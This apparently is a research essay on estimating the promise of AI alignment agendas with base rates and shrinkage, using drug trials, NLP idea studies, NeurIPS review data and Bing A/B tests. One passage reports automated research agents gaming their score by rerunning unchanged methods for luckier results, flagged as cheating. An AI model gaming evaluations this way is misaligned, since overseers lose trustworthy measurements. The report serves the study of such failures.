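| Application to the regulator | 91.8% | 92% |

Someone who knows only that a project is a drug should expect about a 7% chance of approval, but that prior changes with the drug's stage and disease area. A program that has reached Phase III is more than seven times as likely to succeed as one starting Phase I. From Phase I, the approval rate is 19.1% for blood diseases, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory diseases, the last two about a third below the 7% prior.

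The approval rate depends heavily on how researchers count. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, found that 13.8% of programs in data from 2000 to 2015 reached approval, but they got 6.9% when they analyzed the same data by the method most earlier studies had used. That method multiplies the success rates observed in each phase and leaves out unrecorded successes, which makes drugs look less successful than they are. Wong and colleagues instead traced each program's path and filled in missing records, assuming, for example, that a drug with Phase I and Phase III trials must also have passed Phase II.

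The estimated success rate also depends on whether drugs or drug-disease pairs are counted. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counts each drug once, however many diseases its maker tried it on. At 18 large companies, 274 of 2,092 drugs (13%) won approval between 2006 and 2022, and the average of the companies' individual rates is 14.3%. If a drug fails against one disease and succeeds against another, this method counts only a success, while Chancellor's counts one failure and one success. *Dynamic Clinical Success Rates for Drugs in the 21st Century* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats each drug-disease pair separately and puts the recent rate at around 5%. These estimates differ by almost a factor of three, even though the definition of regulatory approval is not in dispute.

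The long-run record is more stable than that range suggests. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) collected 60 failure rates from 25 publications. The average success rate was about 10% in the 1960s, rose to about 20% in the 1980s and fell to about 9% in the 2010s. Several of the paper's authors belong to groups that develop or promote alternatives to animal testing, so they have an interest in showing that current methods fail, but their recent average is within the range of the other estimates. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that success rates across the industry were unchanged from 2024 to 2025.

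Roland also describes a group of drug programs that might warrant a higher prior. At small companies, programs that used AI, mostly to design molecules, passed Phase I 75% of the time in the latest three-year window. They did about as well as comparable programs in Phase II, and too few had finished Phase III to judge. The group is small, but if the 75% is right and the later stages follow Chancellor's averages, the chance of approval is 0.75 × 14%, or about 11%, compared with 6.7% for all drugs. Evidence that a new approach improves one step should change the prior for that step only.

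### Success rates are not values

A project with a low chance of success can still be worth funding. Zhou and colleagues found that 0.6% of programs for treating COVID-19 succeeded, compared with 4.8% for other infectious diseases. Most of the COVID-19 candidates were existing drugs, which companies could try cheaply and quickly, often without a clear reason to expect them to work. A funder might reasonably support many such attempts if each costs little and one success would save many lives. She should use the success rate when estimating the chance that an agenda works, and separately estimate how much good it would do if it did.

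Projects can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether the idea is sound. Filipova and colleagues found that, on average, about 23% of failures were for commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons. An alignment agenda may likewise end because its leader changes jobs, and a funder who counts that as evidence against the method will set her prior too low.

### Transferring the method to alignment

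The numbers from medicine may not apply to alignment, partly because alignment has no regulator to decide which agendas succeeded. When success is rare, a few disputed cases can change the recorded success rate a lot. Suppose 5% of agendas truly succeed, but sympathetic judges also count a tenth of the failures as successes. The recorded rate is then 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14.5%, almost three times the true rate.

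Another problem is that there are few past agendas. If a funder knows of ten comparable agendas and one succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. That range rules out very little, so she will have to combine the record with a broader class, as in the earlier partial pooling example.

The Cochrane weights could be especially misleading for alignment research. In medicine, the cost of enrolling patients and the ethics of exposing them to a treatment limit the size of trials, which helps keep signal-to-noise ratios within a certain range. An alignment researcher can test a method on thousands of prompts for little money and get a z-value of 10. Shrinking that result with the Cochrane prior would leave 97% of it. But using more prompts only reduces the error from the choice of prompts, and the funder mainly doubts that the method will work on other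 models, including ones that nobody has built yet. She would do better to treat each model as one observation, so that a test on six models gives her six observations however many prompts the researcher used. She can then use the variation between models to help judge how far the result generalizes.

The procedure carries over to alignment research. A funder could list every agenda proposed at certain venues over the coming year and write down what would count as success and by what date. She could follow all of them, including those that stop publishing, and record the furthest stage each one reaches, which might be a result on small models, a result on the most capable current models, or regular use by an AI developer. Someone proposing an agenda that has already worked on small models could then compare it with others that got that far, instead of with all proposals. The funder would have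 to avoid counting the small-model result again as evidence in the agenda's favor, since every agenda in that class has one.

Until such a record exists, the medical rates can serve as a rough check. A drug starting Phase I has already passed laboratory and animal tests, yet has only a 5% to 14% chance of approval. A funder who gives an untested theoretical agenda a 50% chance of success should be able to explain why it is so much more likely to succeed than that drug. She might answer that software is quicker to test and needs no license. But a drug company can test its product on the patients it is meant for, while many alignment agendas concern AI systems that don't exist yet.

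## Machine-learning ideas judged before and after they were tried

Most alignment agendas consist largely of machine-learning research, a field in which researchers have recorded both how promising some ideas looked before they were tried and how they turned out. A funder can compare the two to estimate how much weight a judgment of promise deserves. The medical study of laboratory claims didn't allow this comparison because it had only the outcomes.

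### Forty-three ideas carried out

Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford collected research ideas from experts in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. They also had an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, generate ideas on the same topics. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea gave the AI's ideas higher scores.

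In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether the scores held up. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from their preferred topics. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI agent had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments, and each wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details, such as the dataset, but not the core method. A new group of 58 reviewers, who also didn't know whether a human or the AI had written each idea, then scored the results. The table shows average scores out of 10.

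| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further on all four measures. They also ended up below the human ideas' scores, but with only 43 projects that reversal could be due to chance. Most of the differences become significant if each of the 181 reviews is counted as a separate observation, but this overstates the certainty because reviews of the same project are evidence about only one idea.

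Shrinkage depends more on whether the ideas that scored well within each group went on to do well, and mostly they did not. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were tried was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Pooling the two groups gives about 0.02, with a rough 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.33. If the scores before and after are about equally spread out, this correlation is also the shrinkage weight, so reviewers' initial scores for these ideas deserved a weight of a third at most, and possibly none.

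All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, chosen so that one person could test them within three months. Reviewers might be better or worse at judging larger projects.

### How the AI ideas lost their lead

Noise in the first scores explains part of the result. If both groups have the same prior and the same weight w, the AI ideas' 1.17-point lead on effectiveness before the experiments should shrink to w × 1.17 points afterward. A weight of zero would remove the lead but not reverse it. If the AI ideas are truly worse, as their final deficit of 0.66 points suggests, the first reviewers must have been biased toward them.

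Selection could have caused such a bias. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI agent generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic and that a ranking program chose among them. The optimizer's curse applies directly to the ranking program's scores. It would also have inflated the human reviewers' scores if the same misleading features raised both sets of scores.

Six of the AI ideas included human evaluation, which the researchers who carried them out replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. A reviewer of one of these ideas had said that its planned analysis with native speakers could be a major contribution. None of the human ideas needed this change. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell further than the human ideas' scores, so the substitutions explain only a small part of the gap.

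The reviewers were also answering a different question before the experiments. Several wrote that an idea would make a good paper if the experiments succeeded, and scored it on that assumption. Once they had results, almost all of them discussed how well the method worked, and many noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements. A funder can avoid this problem by asking reviewers to estimate separately how valuable an agenda would be if it worked and how likely it is to work.

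Like Flyvbjerg's road data, this study pairs forecasts with outcomes, so it also gives a correction for bias. A funder judging similar ideas would subtract about 0.6 points from a human idea's overall score and 2.0 from an AI idea's before shrinking either score. The 2.0-point correction may not apply to ideas from newer models.

### Predicting which of two ideas works better

Review scores depend partly on taste, even after an idea has been tested. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a more objective test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions and asked which method had won on more benchmarks.

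Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs of NLP ideas. Each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair. The majority vote of the five was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs and on 77% of the full test set. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 and other models of the time scored around 50%.

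A funder can convert these percentages into correlations. If predictions and outcomes are jointly normal with correlation r, the chance of ordering a pair correctly is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians.

| Forecaster | Pairs | Accuracy | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% | about 0 |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned model | 45 | 64.4% | 0.44 |
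| Fine-tuned model, full test set | 1,585 | 77.0% | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned model, unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% | 0.41 |

The figure for the best experts is too high, because Wen and colleagues chose them by their accuracy on these same pairs. The samples are also small, so chance could have shifted the results a lot. The 95% confidence interval for the majority vote runs from about 35% to 63%, and the model's interval on the same pairs runs from about 50% to 77%. On the unpublished ideas, which came from Si's project, the model's interval includes 50%. Only the model's result on the full test set is clearly better than chance, and no experts attempted that set.

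These results show that the outcome of an experiment is partly predictable from a description of the method, but they give little reason to trust a quick expert opinion. A grantmaker who spends a week on a proposal may predict better than someone who spends nine minutes, but she would need a record of her own forecasts to know. Follow-up work has focused on the models. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards.

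### Agreement between raters as a guide to the weight

A funder often has to choose before she has any outcomes, but she can ask two people to estimate the same agendas separately. As before, let P be the prior variance and E the error variance of each estimate. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true values, the two estimates have only the true value in common. Their covariance is then P, and each has variance P + E, so their correlation across many agendas is

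r = P / (P + E)

This is the shrinkage weight for one person's estimate. Averaging n estimates reduces the error variance to E/n. Replacing E with E/n in the formula for the weight, and dividing through by P + E, gives

weight for n raters = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3, one rater's estimate gets a weight of 0.30, and the average of five raters' estimates gets 1.5/2.2 = 0.68. The invented agenda A has a single estimate of 100x with a weight of 0.2. Five independent estimates averaging 100x would raise the weight to 0.56 and the posterior median from 2.5x to about 13x.

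The calculation also requires the estimates to be on the right scale. If every rater doubles both the true differences between agendas and the errors, r stays the same but the correct weight halves. Ratings from 1 to 10 have a similar problem, because the funder must know how much more an agenda rated 8 is worth than one rated 7.

### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice measured how well separate review committees agree on the same papers. In 2014 its organizers sent about 10% of submissions to two committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55.

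The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found that the two committees disagreed on 23% of them, compared with an expected 35% if both had accepted papers at random. The correlation between the committees' scores was 0.575 for the first scores and 0.586 for the final ones. In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

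These correlations are for averages of several reviewers, so the formula has to run backward to give the figure for one. If R is the correlation between averages of n scores, then

r = R / (n − (n − 1)R)

With three reviewers per paper, roughly the usual number, r is about 0.29 for 2014 and 0.31 for 2021. One reviewer's score therefore gets a weight of about 0.3. The reviewers read finished papers with results, so the weight is probably lower for a proposal without results.

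The committees agreed even less about the best papers. In 2021 one committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. If they had picked at random, the lists would have shared about one. The committees chose partly by how broadly interesting a paper was, which is especially subjective. Still, a funder looking for the single best agenda has a similar task, and another careful judge would probably choose a different one.

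Authors were both noisy and biased judges of their own work. The median author gave a paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 26% were accepted. Co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time. A funder given an estimate by an agenda's leader should correct it for optimism before shrinking it.

### When raters share a mistake

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers for having long reference lists would agree and still be wrong. Agreement shows that raters are responding to the same thing, which may not be the value of the work.

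Suppose r is 0.3, but half of what the raters have in common is a mistake. For example, they might all assume that future AI systems will be built in a way that suits a certain kind of agenda. Averaging more of their estimates reduces their separate errors but not the shared one.

| Raters | Weight if errors are independent | Weight if half the agreement is a shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
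| 2 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Five raters with this shared mistake deserve scarcely more weight than one rater whose errors are independent of everyone else's.

The NLP experts agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, although their raw agreement figure looks high. Each expert agreed with the majority of their group 75% of the time, but each person's vote helps form the majority, so five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. Some of the extra agreement may have come from a shared preference for mathematics. The group was right only 49% of the time, and the experts were often wrong about pairs in which the more mathematically complex method did worse.

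The 2014 conference data contain another hint of shared errors. Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model that splits each score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's general leniency and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. With leniency removed, quality and personal opinion each account for half of the variance, which implies a correlation of 0.50 between two reviewers of the same paper. They consider this consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between committees. But 0.50 applies to single reviews, and averages of three such reviews should have a correlation of 0.75. The observed 0.55 is well below that, given its standard error of 0.065. Reviewers on the same committee seem to have agreed with each other more than with the other committee, perhaps because they discussed the papers.

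A funder who calculated the weight from reviewers on one committee would therefore get 0.50 instead of 0.29. She should estimate r from people who haven't discussed the agendas and who disagree about how AI is likely to become dangerous. If the correlation between researchers from rival schools of thought is much lower than the correlation between colleagues, the lower figure is safer.

Even that figure is only an upper limit if the raters agree about the wrong thing. Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with the logarithm of each paper's citation count seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 for accepted papers, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.22 for the rejected papers they could trace. Accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to see, and citations measure popularity as well as quality. Reviewers' separate ratings of their own confidence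 predicted citations better, with a correlation of 0.25, possibly because clearly written papers are easier both to judge and to cite. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers than strong ones. If alignment reviewers are similar, a funder can use their scores to reject poor proposals but should rely on them much less to rank the rest.

### Automated researchers and a prior for small ideas

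Testing an idea used to take a person weeks, so collections of tested ideas stayed small. AI agents can now test some kinds of ideas much faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). For each attempt, an agent proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes and received a score based on several public benchmarks. It could then use the score to choose its next method. The agents tried 1,601 methods in all.

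For each of the ten behaviors, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 alignment researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea for one of seven behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

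The comparison favored the agents, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which Chen and colleagues say biases it upward. If all 150 methods had been equally good, with normally distributed errors, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard deviations of the error. Some agents tried to exploit this by rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Such reruns made up 26 of the 39 attempts flagged as cheating. To guard against selection bias, Chen and colleagues also tested the chosen methods with Petri, an automated auditing tool whose scores were not used to choose them. The methods still beat the original models in almost every test.

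Runs like these could supply a measured prior for small ideas. Retraining a sample of the methods with different random seeds and scoring them again would give the error variance. Subtracting that from the variance of all the scores would give the prior variance, as with the Cochrane trials. Raters could then read the write-ups and predict the scores, and the slope of the actual scores against the predictions would be the weight to give their judgment. The agents had to finish each write-up before seeing its result, so this step would need no new experiments.

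The 1,601 methods are not an independent sample of possible ideas, because the agents read each other's results and copied what worked. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach. Scores also rose during each run, so an average over the whole run would be too high a prior for someone's first attempt. The human ideas are a better comparison for a first attempt. On three of the seven behaviors, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model had kept its general abilities. That standard is harsh, because a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero.

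### From small ideas to whole agendas

The agents could test so many methods because each test was quick and produced a number. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out problems where success is hard to measure, such as supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Many alignment agendas address those problems. Chen and colleagues titled their first version *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then narrowed the title to "well-characterized" failures in a later version.

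They also expect some harder failures to appear only after an AI system has been working for days. Researchers could then run far fewer tests, so they would have to predict which ideas are worth testing. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to make those predictions, building on work by Wen and colleagues. A model trained on half-hour experiments might not predict the results of long ones, though, so it would need a separate record of forecasts and outcomes for those.

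A benchmark gain is also only part of an agenda's value. For all ten behaviors, the best methods lowered the models' scores on an instruction-following test, and for five behaviors the drop was 9.5 to 12 points. The methods still passed the check on general abilities because the test was too small to distinguish these drops from noise. A developer might refuse to use a method with that side effect, and the agenda behind it would then achieve little despite its good safety scores.

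An agenda can have a high chance of success even when each of its ideas has a low one, because it can try many ideas and needs only one or two to work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agenda tests 50 ideas that succeed or fail independently, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But the ideas within an agenda usually depend on a common assumption, such as that researchers can read a model's goals from its internal activity. If that assumption has a 50% chance of being false, and no idea can work without it, the agenda's chance of success cannot exceed 50% however many ideas it tests. Thousands of short experiments could give the funder a good estimate of how often single ideas work, but she would still need evidence from whole agendas to estimate how likely the common assumption is to be false.

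## Product experiments at Bing and the problem of rare large successes

A funder who shrinks every high estimate risks rejecting the few agendas that matter most. If one agenda in twenty produces most of the benefit of alignment research, rejecting it could be a worse mistake than funding many failures. In 2016, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, argued for accepting such failures, an approach it called hits-based giving. A hits-based funder expects most grants to achieve little and relies on a few large successes to make up for the rest.

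How much this should reduce the discount depends on how value is distributed across agendas and what kind of errors the estimates have. Researchers have measured both for changes to Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

### The spread of results at Bing

Bing's engineers test a change with an A/B test, which shows the new version to a random group of users and the old one to the rest. Microsoft Bing's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) reports that less than a third of tested ideas improve what they were designed to improve, and that the share is even lower at Bing, which engineers have already refined for years.

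*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 1,466 of these tests, averaging 19 million users each. Its main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they wanted. The average measured change was 0.001%, with an SD of 0.063 percentage points. The middle half of the results spanned 0.036 points, compared with about 0.085 for a normal distribution with the same SD. The best result was a gain of 1.5%, or 24 SDs. Most ideas had almost no effect, but a few had very large ones. Engineers valued a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars.

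Azevedo and colleagues then separated true effects from noise, much as van Zwet and colleagues did for medical trials. They used a Student t distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails can be heavy. Far from the center, the share of ideas with an effect larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail. The 2018 version estimates α at 1.15. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, a 2019 overview by Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, uses 1.31. At that value, effects ten times as large are only about 20 times as rare. The top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of the gains, according to a later version of the study quoted in the marketing newsletter *The inequality of A/B testing*.

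### A discount that depends on the size of the result

When α is below 2, the variance of true effects is infinite, so the usual formula for the shrinkage weight, which needs a finite prior variance, does not apply. The correct discount then depends on the size of the result. The overview allows a comparison with a normal prior that has roughly the same mean and variance as the Bing data, using a standard error of 0.0224 percentage points, which is typical for a test with 20 million users.

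| Measured gain | Gain in standard errors | Expected true gain, heavy-tailed prior | Expected true gain, normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 2.4 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.6 | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.15% | 6.7 | about 0.14% | 0.059% |

The heavy-tailed figures for the two smaller gains follow from Azevedo and colleagues' advice on when to adopt an idea. If adopting an idea costs as much as a 0.01% gain is worth, Bing should require a result of at least 2.39 standard errors, the point at which the expected true gain equals the cost. If it costs as much as a 0.05% gain is worth, the threshold is 3.61 standard errors.

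A measured gain of 0.054% would pass a conventional significance test, but the expected true gain is only 19% of that. Most ideas at Bing have tiny effects, so such a result is probably luck. For a measured gain of 0.081%, which is half again as large, the expected true gain is five times as large. A normal prior shrinks every result to about 40% of its measured size, so it shrinks the smaller gain too little and the larger one too much, as it did with small and large effects in the Cochrane trials.

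Tweedie's formula, which the overview also describes, explains why. When errors are normal with variance E,

posterior mean = x + E × (slope of log m at x)

where x is the estimate and m is the density of all estimates. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, log m is a parabola. Its slope steepens in proportion to the distance from the mean, so shrinkage removes the same fraction of every result. If m has a heavy tail, the slope far from the center is about −(α + 1)/x, and shrinkage removes only E(α + 1)/x. That amount gets smaller as the result gets larger. For the 0.15% gain, it is about 0.008 points.

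### When large estimates stand and when they collapse

The errors in Bing's experiments have thin tails because each result averages over millions of users, but an estimate of an agenda's value may contain much larger mistakes. Heavy-tailed errors have the opposite effect from heavy-tailed values. The next table shows this with the posterior mean when value and error both have an SD of 1 and the prior mean is zero. The heavy-tailed distribution is a Student t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to that SD.

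| Estimate | Normal value, normal error | Heavy-tailed value, normal error | Normal value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 |

An estimate is the sum of a true value and an error. When both are normally distributed, each accounts on average for a fixed share of the estimate's distance from the prior mean. When only the true value has a heavy tail, an estimate of 20 is almost certainly a real success, because errors of that size are very rare. The same estimate is almost certainly a mistake if only the error has a heavy tail, and the funder should then return to the prior mean.

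If value and error both have the same heavy-tailed distribution, the posterior mean for an estimate of 10 is 5, but the true value is probably close to either 10 or 0, so the funder has roughly even odds of backing a success or a failure. Multiplying the estimate by the probability that it is right, as Toby Ord proposed for flawed arguments, is a good approximation in this case.

Errors can have a heavy tail just because the funder doesn't know which estimates are careful. Suppose agendas have a prior mean of 0 and an SD of 0.5 in log10 units, as before. Half of all estimates have an error SD of 0.5, the other half have an error SD of 2, and the funder can't tell from a proposal which kind it contains. An estimate of 10x could easily be careful, so it shrinks to about 2.0x (converting the posterior mean back from logs). An estimate of 100x is probably careless and shrinks to about 1.5x. The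 shrunken figure rises slightly for much higher estimates, reaching 1.7x for a claim of 10,000x, because the funder has assumed that no error SD exceeds 2. If she allowed for arbitrarily careless estimates, the figure could keep falling toward the prior mean.

This supports Karnofsky's claim that a bigger number can deserve less belief, even if errors don't grow in proportion to the claim. It also means that if the researcher can show her estimate is one of the careful ones, her 100x shrinks to 10x instead of 1.5x.

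### An agenda that might be worth a hundred others

A simple prior can represent a field with a few hits. Suppose 95% of agendas are worth 1 and 5% are hits worth 100. The prior mean is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95, and the hits account for 84% of all value. Suppose a researcher estimates that her agenda is worth 100.

If errors are normal in log10 units with standard deviation s, this estimate requires an error of 2 for an ordinary agenda and no error for a hit. A hit is then exp(2/s²) times as likely as an ordinary agenda to produce it. When s is 1, that ratio is 7.4. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 5 to 95 gives posterior odds of 0.39, or a 28% chance of a hit. The expected value is 0.28 × 100 + 0.72 × 1 = 29.

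| Error SD in log10 units | Chance that the agenda is a hit | Expected value | Expected value under a normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 99 | 11 |
| 1 | 28% | 29 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 8% | 9 | 2.5 |

The last column uses a normal prior with the same mean and variance in log units. A funder who used this prior would undervalue the agenda by a factor of about seven when s is 1, and by nine when s is 0.5. The objection to heavy discounting is correct to that extent, for the reason Ord gave against thin-tailed priors.

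But the estimate still needs a substantial discount unless it is precise. An error SD of 1, the factor of ten assumed for agenda A, reduces the estimate from 100 to 29. An error SD of 2 reduces it to 9, not far above what the funder would expect of an agenda she knew nothing about.

The result also depends on how common hits are. If only 0.5% of agendas were worth 100, the expected value at an error SD of 1 would be 4.5 instead of 29. A short record of past agendas would not be enough to establish how common hits are, because twenty agendas in a row without a hit would occur 36% of the time if hits make up 5% of agendas, and 90% of the time if they make up 0.5%.

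### Telling hits from errors

Hits-based giving and shrinkage are compatible. Suppose the funder can also make a safe grant worth 20. At an error SD of 1, agendas estimated at 100 are worth 29 on average, so she should fund them even though 72% will turn out to be ordinary. At an error SD of 2, 92% will be ordinary and the average falls to 9, so she should make the safe grant.

Both policies produce mostly failures, so a high failure rate does not by itself show that a funder is choosing badly. A long run without any success is more informative. Ten grants would all fail about 4% of the time if the error SD were 1, and about 44% of the time if it were 2. A hits-based funder should therefore decide in advance what counts as a hit and how many failures would make her doubt her estimates.

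If a few agendas have estimates of 1,000x and the rest are near 1x, she cannot tell from the estimates alone whether the values or the errors have a heavy tail. Azevedo and colleagues faced the same ambiguity, since a fault in an experiment can look like a huge effect. For example, a redirect that makes the new page load more slowly biases a test against that page. They warned that a few such faults could make thin-tailed effects look heavy-tailed, and excluded tests that showed signs of technical problems. They could also calculate how large the remaining errors should be, because Bing assigns users to the two versions at random. They note that nobody could recover the distribution of true effects from the results without known errors or additional data.

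A second measurement can help distinguish real large effects from errors. The 2019 overview by Azevedo and colleagues describes a method that randomly splits each A/B test in two and uses the result in one half to predict the result in the other. If large effects in one half reappear in the other, they deserve little shrinkage. A funder with independent estimates from two people could check how the second person rated the agendas that the first rated above 100x. If the second person rated most of them near 1x, the high ratings are probably errors. If the second person also rated them highly, the agendas may be real hits, or both people may have made the same mistake.

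A Bing test with 20 million users has about the same standard error whether the true effect is 0.01% or 1%, so a large effect stands out. An agenda's estimate is a product of guesses, and its error usually grows with the estimate, as Karnofsky assumed for rough claims. Lognormal values have a fairly heavy tail in ordinary units, yet agenda A's estimate of 100x still got a shrinkage weight of only 0.2 on the log scale. Very large estimates would avoid heavy shrinkage only if agenda values had a tail that remained heavy after taking logs, and a few agendas being much better than the rest does not establish that.

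Azevedo and colleagues advise against extrapolating their findings to smaller or newer products, or to very different settings such as anti-poverty programs, so Bing's tail coefficient should not be used in a model of alignment research. The Bing experiments are still evidence that a few ideas can produce most of the gains in a field, and the same analysis can be used to check whether this happens elsewhere.

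### Many small tests and cheap pilots

A heavy tail also changes how precisely a funder should test each idea. In *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) argue for running a few large, precise experiments when most gains come from typical ideas, and for testing more ideas with less precision when most gains come from rare large successes.

The dividing line is a tail coefficient of 3, and a rough calculation in the 2018 version by Azevedo and colleagues explains why. Suppose a firm adopts only ideas whose measured effect is many standard errors above zero, so that it rarely adopts a lucky failure. The standard error is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of users in each test, so larger tests let the firm detect smaller successes. With a tail coefficient of α, the value it captures per idea is proportional to

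n^((α − 1)/2)

If α is 3, this is n, so doubling the size of a test captures twice as much value, the same as testing two ideas instead of one. Above 3, larger tests do better. Bing's α is 1.15, which makes the exponent 0.075, so a test with half as many users captures 95% as much value, and two such tests capture 1.9 times as much as one full-sized test. The formula implies that a test with 1 million users captures 80% of the value of one with 20 million, close to the 75% in the full model. In the later version quoted by the newsletter, testing 20% more ideas with the same total number of users raises productivity by 17%, assuming the additional ideas are as good as the current ones.

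Even within Bing, the advice depends on what the engineers measure. On two measures of users' long-term engagement, Azevedo and colleagues estimated tail coefficients of 4.0 and 3.8, which favor large tests. Engineers consider these measures more important, but changes in them are very hard to detect. Alignment has a similar gap between scores on today's benchmarks, which a researcher can raise quickly, and the safety of future AI systems. Evidence of rare large gains on the benchmarks would not show that gains in safety are equally concentrated.

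An alignment funder can run a small test by making a pilot grant, which pays for early work on an agenda before she decides whether to fund the rest. Take the agenda with an estimate of 100 and an error SD of 2, which has an 8% chance of being a hit. The funder has $10 million, and her safe alternative is worth 20 per dollar, or 200 million in total. Suppose a $1 million pilot would give her a new, independent estimate with an error SD of 0.5. She then gives the other $9 million to the agenda if its expected value per dollar, given both estimates, is above 20, and to the safe alternative otherwise. The expected total is about 233 million, even if the pilot achieves nothing beyond the estimate. She usually makes the safe grant, but occasionally finds an agenda worth five times as much.

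If the pilot's estimate also has an error SD of 2, the expected total falls to about 187 million, and she should skip the pilot. A cheap test is valuable only if its results can distinguish a hit from an ordinary agenda. At Bing, a small test is noisier than a large one but measures the same thing. A pilot on small AI models may measure something else, because a method can succeed on them for reasons that don't apply to larger ones. Before paying for a pilot, the funder should ask what result would lead her to reject the agenda, and how often a worthless agenda would pass.

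### Spreading the money

A funder who doubts her estimates may prefer to divide her money among several agendas. In *we can do better than argmax*, Gavin and Jan criticize the common advice to put everything into the top option, which they call argmax. They propose a kind of softmax, which divides the money among several options according to the funder's confidence in each. They think it suits a community working toward a shared goal, and situations in which some opportunities are brief or not yet known.

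In the standard softmax formula, each option's share of the money is proportional to exp(value/T), where a higher T spreads the money more evenly. After shrinkage, agenda A had a mean value of 4.3x and agenda B 7.2x. If T is 3, A gets 28% of the money and B 72%. If T is 1, A gets 5%. The choice of T needs a justification, as does the choice of ten average reviews on BeerAdvocate. The estimates also still need to be shrunk first, because softmax with T at 3 gives practically all the money to A, the wrong agenda, when applied to the raw estimates of 100x for A and 10x for B.

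A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *we can do better than argmax* replied that declining returns already explain most of the need to spread effort. Declining returns are a better basis than T for dividing the funder's money, because how fast returns decline is at least partly observable. If an agenda's total value grows with the square root of its funding, the best shares are proportional to the squares of the values, which gives A 26% and B 74%.

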